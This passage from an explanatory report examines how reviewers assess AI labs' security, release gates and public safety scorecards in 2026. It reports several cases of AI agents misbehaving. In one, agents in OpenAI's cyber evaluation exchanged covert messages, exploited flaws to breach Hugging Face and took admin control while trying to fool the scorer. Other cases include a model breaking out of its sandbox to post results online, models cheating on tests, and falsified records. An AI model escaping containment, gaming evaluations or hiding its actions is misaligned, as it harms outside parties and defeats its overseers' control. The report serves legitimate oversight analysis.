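The agents instead found a way to exchange messages through an internal service for installing software. They used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

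OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. But the individual sandboxes depended on a shared service with its own internet connection. An assessor who tested one sandbox at a time could have found each one secure and missed the weakness they shared.

OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. It ran this software on many major training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company refined its monitoring methods with hindsight from the incident, so this is weaker evidence of how the system would have performed in July.

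The safeguards on OpenAI's public products were a poor guide to how well its test environment was protected. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Assessing only the public product would have been an example of what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness.

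OpenAI's response to early warnings was also inadequate. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of the response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

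Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

A reviewer could test OpenAI's security alerts by staging one without warning and seeing who responds, how quickly, and whether that person can stop the evaluation. This would be more useful than a checklist, under which OpenAI might have received credit because it had alerts and some of them worked. OpenAI has since made the response easier to check. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

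The test's design also contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. When agents had no legitimate way to complete a task, they kept looking for other ways to succeed. Flawed test problems can therefore create a security risk as well as a misleading score.

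On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, according to an Anadolu Agency report that month. OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown flaws, whereas Anthropic traced its breaches to the way its evaluations were set up. Even a thorough review of a sandbox's design can miss a configuration error, so a reviewer would also need to check the settings before each run. The disclosure came more than three months after the earliest of these evaluations, which raises the question of how long Anthropic took to notice the breaches.

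### What earlier assessments had covered

RAND's scale was a poor fit for these failures because its 2024 report was about people stealing model weights. A developer could have protected its weights well while its agents attacked another company. Many of the measures RAND recommends, such as isolated networks and independent layers of security, would also help contain a model, but an assessor would have to apply them to test environments, which RAND did not set out to cover.

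The Future of Life Institute published its summer index in the month of the breach, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The index includes an indicator for the technical controls companies apply to their models internally, but its researchers worked mainly from public documents and company answers, and could not inspect a sandbox or check which evaluations OpenAI was monitoring.

METR came closest to predicting the breach. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which supplied non-public information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes, gained permissions they shouldn't have had or tried to hide what they had done. METR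 had identified this kind of behaviour two months before the breach. Predicting the breach itself would also have required testing whether OpenAI's sandboxes could withstand many agents working together.

*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect stronger security controls alone to prevent escapes. If the researchers are right, a security assessment also has to consider how likely a model is to try to escape.

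### What the outside investigators could establish

OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had received, how they cooperated and whether they tried to hide their actions.

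The investigators first had two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this material, the company invited them back twice. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

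The reviewers tested how complete the material was by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts were incomplete, so the records captured a little over 90% of that activity. This check makes their account of the board much more credible than OpenAI's assurance alone would have.

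With this evidence, Wijk and colleagues established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They believed the scorer would check how they had found their answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

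The investigators were less certain about individual episodes. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too many for three people to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack. It also made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot.

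Wijk and colleagues could not question the main research model, to which OpenAI had restricted access, or search the company's infrastructure themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings.

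The agreed scope left out most of what a security assessor would want to know. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. These dates excluded the first warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also had no mandate to assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate.

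OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings and identify improvements. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, while METR and Redwood published their own conclusions. The public therefore has an outside account of how the agents behaved but depends largely on OpenAI's own report for information about the state of its security.

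## How do reviewers assess the decision to release a model?

Staff at OpenAI had several warnings before the July breach and still went ahead with the tests. Developers write safety frameworks partly to keep themselves from going ahead in the same way when test results are worrying.

Reviewers can study the text of a company's framework, which is public, or the decisions the company makes under it, which are harder to see. They can judge from the text whether the company has given itself a workable rule, but they need to see the decisions to tell whether the rule ever stops a release.

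### From trigger to later review

A deployment gate starts with a trigger, an event that requires the company to assess a model. In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the trigger is the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version needs a full assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A reviewer should look for upgrades that the company classed as minor, since these can reach the public without a new full assessment.

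Anthropic's 2024 policy called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also accounts for more efficient training methods, or after six months of improvements in post-training. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever the company releases a significantly more capable model. Anyone can check the dates of the reports, but Anthropic decides which models count as "significantly more capable".

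The company then tests what the model can do. Google DeepMind builds its "early warning evaluations" around particular threats, and tries to give the model the software tools and computing time that a capable user would. Researchers call this elicitation. If elicitation is weak, a model looks safer than it is, and the published score may not reveal the problem. According to the policy page of Anthropic (2026), the company reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company judged that this posed minimal risk.

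The developer then compares its test results with a threshold. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the one for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". No test measures expected harm directly, so the company needs an argument that connects its test results to real-world harm. Google DeepMind also sets lower "alert thresholds", which should warn it that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may add safeguards. If it judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may also move the alert threshold. A reviewer would want a record of each change to the threshold and the reason for it.

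If the model has reached a critical level, the company must show that the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable. Google DeepMind supports this judgement with a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), an example of such an argument, divides its case on misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Reviewers can examine each claim separately and ask whether the conclusion would still hold if that claim were false.

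Someone then has to approve the release. Google DeepMind's framework assigns this to "the appropriate governance function" but does not identify it. The approval may cover everyone or only a small group of trusted testers, since a limited release can be acceptable even when a wide one is not.

After release, a company should keep checking whether its reasons for releasing the model still hold. Google DeepMind may update a safety case when monitoring or an incident brings new information, and sends important changes back for approval. The best evidence that these checks work would be a case where a company tightened its safeguards or withdrew a model because of what it learned from them.

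### How much a low test score can show

Suppose a company gives a model a dangerous task 30 times and the model never succeeds. If the trials are independent and the model's true success rate is *p*, the probability of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)^30, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. The company can therefore rule out success rates above about 9.5% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

A success rate of 9.5% could be very dangerous. A model with that rate would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and an attacker may be able to try far more than ten times. To lower the upper limit to 1%, the company would need 299 trials without a success.

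The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty attempts with the same prompt may all fail for the same reason, such as a broken software tool, in which case they provide little more evidence than one attempt. The limit applies only to the set-up the company tested, and a better prompt or more computing time could raise the success rate. Before accepting that a model is below a threshold, a reviewer should know how many trials there were, how much the tasks varied and how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed.

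How evaluators score a test can matter even more. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

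METR's standard method counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, and it gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

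None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task as intended, or may have found an easier way. Counting the attempt as a failure can therefore understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do.

METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but the test METR designed to measure this ability did little to support it.

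Anthropic has had similar difficulty with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

### Three frameworks compared

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ most in who makes the decision and how early the gates apply. The table covers the latest version of each that was public by mid-2026. The oldest is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025. In May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for regulators, it described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company planned to revise its rules.

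| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Thresholds for known chemical or biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
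| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who can override | The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can refuse approval, but only if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | Leadership can override the advisory group | Unspecified "escalation procedures" |
| Is further training gated? | Firm promises to delay apply only in two situations that depend on competitors | Yes, at Critical. High requires security controls during development | Only through security for the weights |
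| Is internal use gated? | The officer approves relevant decisions, and some models require a public analysis within 30 days | At Critical, safeguards apply whatever the deployment plans | Only high-risk uses, and only for research and misalignment levels |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

On paper, OpenAI has the clearest requirements for release, since its rules for Critical models already apply during development. But its framework's sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the required safeguards work. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected to this omission and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

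Google DeepMind applies its misuse safeguards only to external deployment because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent its own staff from misusing a model. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, its deployment requirements also cover high-risk internal deployment, because harm from these models could begin inside the company. How much internal use is covered depends on what the company classifies as high-risk.

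The companies also describe similar dangers with different precision. Google DeepMind's first threshold for AI research applies when a model's use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic's corresponding threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic's version is easier to apply, but only if the company can measure progress precisely enough to identify a doubling.

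All three companies may consider what their rivals do when deciding whether to release a model. Google DeepMind reasons that if a similar model is already public with weaker safeguards, releasing its own adds little risk. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A model judged too risky to release could therefore be approved later without becoming any safer, because a competitor had released one with weaker safeguards.

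Anthropic allows similar reasoning but attaches more conditions. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the Board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. If the company also considers the industry-wide risk high, it must explain how the comparison affected its assessment and what it did to raise public awareness. These conditions make the reasoning easier for outsiders to check but don't reduce the risk.

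### Grading the design

Reviewers grade a framework in two main ways. One is to check which common elements it contains. METR looks for nine, and in December 2025 it counted how many of the twelve published frameworks had each. All twelve described deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updates, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests.

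A list like this reveals gaps quickly but shows little about quality, because a vague promise of accountability counts as much as a detailed one. Such a list also goes out of date. For example, METR credited Anthropic with conditions for halting development based on a policy that the company replaced about two months later.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how developers manage risk, instead grades each framework on four dimensions:

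- **Risk identification** covers how the company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept, and how it turns that limit into thresholds it can measure.
- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards and the evidence that they work.
- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company reports.

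Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on these dimensions in 2025, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. One reason for the low scores was that companies generally didn't state in numbers how much risk they would accept. The scores predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

Anthropic's current policy shows how a reviewer might apply the governance dimension, and it has several strengths. A named officer is responsible for carrying out the policy. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't work under that officer, and any report about the officer's own conduct goes to a board member. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report unredacted, and roughly once a year an outside reviewer checks whether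 the company followed its main procedures.

The policy is weaker on independence. The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives complaints about it. The officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, who also has to consider competitors and revenue. The Board and the Trust usually learn of a decision after it has been made. The annual outside review covers procedure, so reviewers could find full compliance even if the company had judged the risk poorly. Anthropic can also publish a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect, if the Board has approved it.

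A grader could reasonably give this framework high marks for internal reporting but much lower marks for independence when the decision is made. Google DeepMind would be harder to grade because its framework states that responsibilities are clearly defined at every level of the organisation but does not describe them.

All these grades concern how the process is designed. To find out how it works in practice, a reviewer would have to ask how many violations staff had reported, what happened to those reports, and whether the officer had ever refused a release.

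### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a much firmer stopping rule. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had promised since 2023 to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

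Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a list of measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do and a more demanding list of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic aims to advance the industry-wide measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason for revising its safety pledge is that the danger to society depends on every leading developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of consensus on federal regulation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

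Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions before it proceeds.

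These promises do not cover the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Both also require knowledge of competitors' unreleased models or private safety work, and Anthropic admits it will often lack enough information to know whether they apply. The policy allows the company to pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider doing so.

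Some critics regard the change as a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that people had relied on the earlier commitments and that the reversal will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old rule. In a second post, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that Anthropic could have made its original promise conditional on other companies' behaviour, but presented it as unconditional.

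According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's summer index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This is a reason to check the panel's claim, but Anthropic's own documents confirm the part about Anthropic.

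Developers reply that a promise only one company keeps may achieve very little. Google DeepMind makes the same argument in its framework, stating that some of its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

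The developers are right that one company's pause would not stop the others. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which careful companies pause and reckless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the rule before it had to face the consequences of following it. In return, outsiders get regular Risk Reports and, in some cases, a published external review. They can now learn more about Anthropic's reasoning, but they have fewer commitments to hold the company to.

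### A model whose failures the tests missed

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why a release review cannot end when a model passes a test. That spring, the company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model then behaved in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

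In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal chat. The competition's rules called for a public submission, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results on the internet. Earlier models had given up when they hit the same barrier. In another case, the model worked around a security scanner through a series of steps, each of which looked acceptable on its own.

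OpenAI's tests had not reflected how long the model would work or how persistent it would be, and many of its controls checked only one action at a time. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When it recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, then restored limited access.

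The release check failed at the testing stage, but the later review worked because OpenAI had limited access to the model and was watching how staff used it. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI chose the cases, ran the new test and judged the severity of the remaining failures itself. In its account published on 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention since it restored access several weeks earlier. This covered only internal use, not the test environment from which other agents had broken into Hugging Face that month.

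Visible misbehaviour can also be somewhat reassuring. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted that the model's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly obvious, and that OpenAI had detected incidents and shared them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably notice more serious problems too. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Reviewers therefore can't treat a fall in reported incidents as proof of improvement.

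### From "cannot rule out" to release

The next major test of OpenAI's gates came in August, when the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It reached this conclusion after several days of internal testing and advice from experts, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical capability presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe threat with no ready precedent.

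OpenAI acted on this uncertainty. Reuters reported on 7 August that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. This is one of the clearest public examples of a developer pausing work before release because of a capability threshold.

The pause delayed Astra's release only briefly. On 1 September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was the first model to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with ordinary paying customers to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI said it would widen access and loosen some of these restrictions over time.

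OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after the "cannot rule out" finding. That may have been enough time, since the framework allows a company to release a Critical model once its safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards met that standard. An outside reviewer would want to know how often skilled attackers had defeated the restrictions, who approved the release, and whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group had objected.

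The UK AI Security Institute later published results from testing a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber-misuse filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These figures show that the model needed strong safeguards, but because the filters were off, they don't measure how well the released product was protected.

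OpenAI also paused other work that summer and autumn. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

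In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If so, a pre-release check worked as intended and stopped a commercially valuable release. The reported reason was the model's behaviour, but the thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern capabilities, so a reviewer who looked only at those thresholds could have missed the problem.

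### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic had to apply its threshold for automated AI research. A company reaches this threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year. At double the speed, training would become 81 times more effective in a year, which is two years' normal progress.

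This is hard to measure because the company must estimate how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July. Under the July version, the threshold does not apply if AI tools merely keep an otherwise slowing field moving at its usual pace. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

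METR spent several months examining the question with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's researchers estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The threshold requires a doubling, and the range extends well below and above that, so the estimate alone can't show whether Anthropic had reached it.

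On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the evidence and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also defended the company's heavy redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

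Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated the day before the filing and stated that the model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

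The distinction affects what Anthropic must do next. Its policy requires an external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no existing model has, that requirement may not yet apply. The promises to delay cover models that Anthropic will develop "imminently", but only under the conditions about competitors. The 2025 policy would have required a company that expected to cross a threshold to have adequate safeguards ready or pause.

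Anthropic chose to delay training its next generation of models. In November, its chief executive, Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training them. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that this moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic also reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

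This gate comes much earlier than most of those in the published frameworks. In September, OpenAI similarly called for safety cases before large training runs, and Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before training or internal deployment. At an early gate, the company has not yet spent months building the model, so it has less reason to talk itself into using it. However, nobody can test the model yet, so the decision depends more on forecasts and on the condition of the company's safeguards. To judge Anthropic's delay, a reviewer would need the new standard in writing and, before training begins in January, evidence that the company has met it.

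## How do public scorecards turn evidence into grades?

Few people have time to read the safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports of every leading AI developer. Public scorecards condense this material into grades that anyone can compare. One of the broadest is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published since November 2024.

The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and was still the latest listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page in early December. Its evidence ends on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's release of Astra or Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run.

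### From evidence to a grade

The institute's staff began with public documents, news reports and the results of existing safety tests. In April 2026, they also sent nine companies a survey of 35 questions on matters that developers rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing rules and the internal use of models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, replied. The staff then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

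- **Risk assessment (6 indicators)** covers a company's tests for dangerous capabilities and the outside testing it allows.
- **Current harms (9)** covers models' scores on safety tests, protection of users' privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks (4)** grades the published policies on SaferAI's four dimensions.
- **Existential safety (4)** covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
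- **Governance and accountability (4)** covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing (10)** covers openness about products and risks, voluntary commitments and positions on new laws.

The amount of evidence varies widely between companies. The grading sheet for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 lists five kinds of test for biological and chemical risks, including sessions in which nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed the model. The corresponding entry for DeepSeek's V4 reads "Not Mentioned".

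Seven outside experts, all volunteers, graded the companies. Six are academics and the seventh founded an advocacy group. They graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain.

The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so reviewers could emphasise what they thought mattered most. In governance, for example, one reviewer might give a company a B for its well-written whistleblowing policy, while another might give it a D for how it has treated staff who spoke up. The average would be a C, and because individual grades are confidential, readers can't tell whether the panel agreed on that grade or was split.

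The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, regardless of how many indicators it has. If a reviewer weighted the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four existential-safety indicators would make up about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators about 1.7%.

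### Letters and decimals

The index uses a US grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero. A plus sign adds 0.3 and a minus sign subtracts 0.3. The table compares the July 2026 scores with those from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition. The last column shows the letter grade closest to each company's July 2026 score.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Closest letter |
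|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | D |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | D− |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | D− |
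| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | – | F |

The institute appears to round scores down. Anthropic has a C+ even though its score of 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B−, and OpenAI has a C even though its score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. The institute seems to round domain grades down too, because the average of a company's six domain letters is lower than its published score for all nine companies. Anthropic's letters, for example, average 2.55.

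Rounding down is a reasonable convention, and the institute describes its letter values as grade boundaries. Rounding to the closest letter instead would raise six of the nine grades by one step and leave Mistral as the only company with an F. One of the institute's main findings, that a company from each of the United States, China and Europe failed, therefore depends partly on how it rounds.

Rounding also distorts comparisons between editions. OpenAI lost a letter grade when its score fell by 0.03 points, while Google DeepMind kept its C after a fall more than twice as large. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, which is much harder to dismiss as insignificant.

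OpenAI's 0.03 drop could easily come from the reviewers. In the winter edition, at least three reviewers had to grade each domain. If exactly three did, one reviewer lowering one grade by a single step would reduce the overall score by about 0.02, so two such changes would explain the entire drop. Two of the eight winter reviewers had also left the panel, and one new member had joined. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C is therefore very weak evidence that its practices got worse.

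A steady overall score can hide larger changes in individual domains. Anthropic's overall score barely changed, but its letter grade rose in four domains and fell in the other two. Its risk assessment grade dropped from a B to a C+, as did OpenAI's, even though the institute reports that OpenAI now leads that domain.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B−, even though one reviewer thought the company's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The published average doesn't show whether other reviewers disagreed or gave more weight to the detail in Anthropic's new policy.

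The report's text and table also differ in places. The text gives OpenAI a C+ for its score of 2.28, while the table gives it a C. The text states that no company exceeds a C− in existential safety, which is technically true but suggests that at least one company earned a C−. The best grade in the table is a D+. Anyone who quotes the index should use the table, and preferably the decimals.

### Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai

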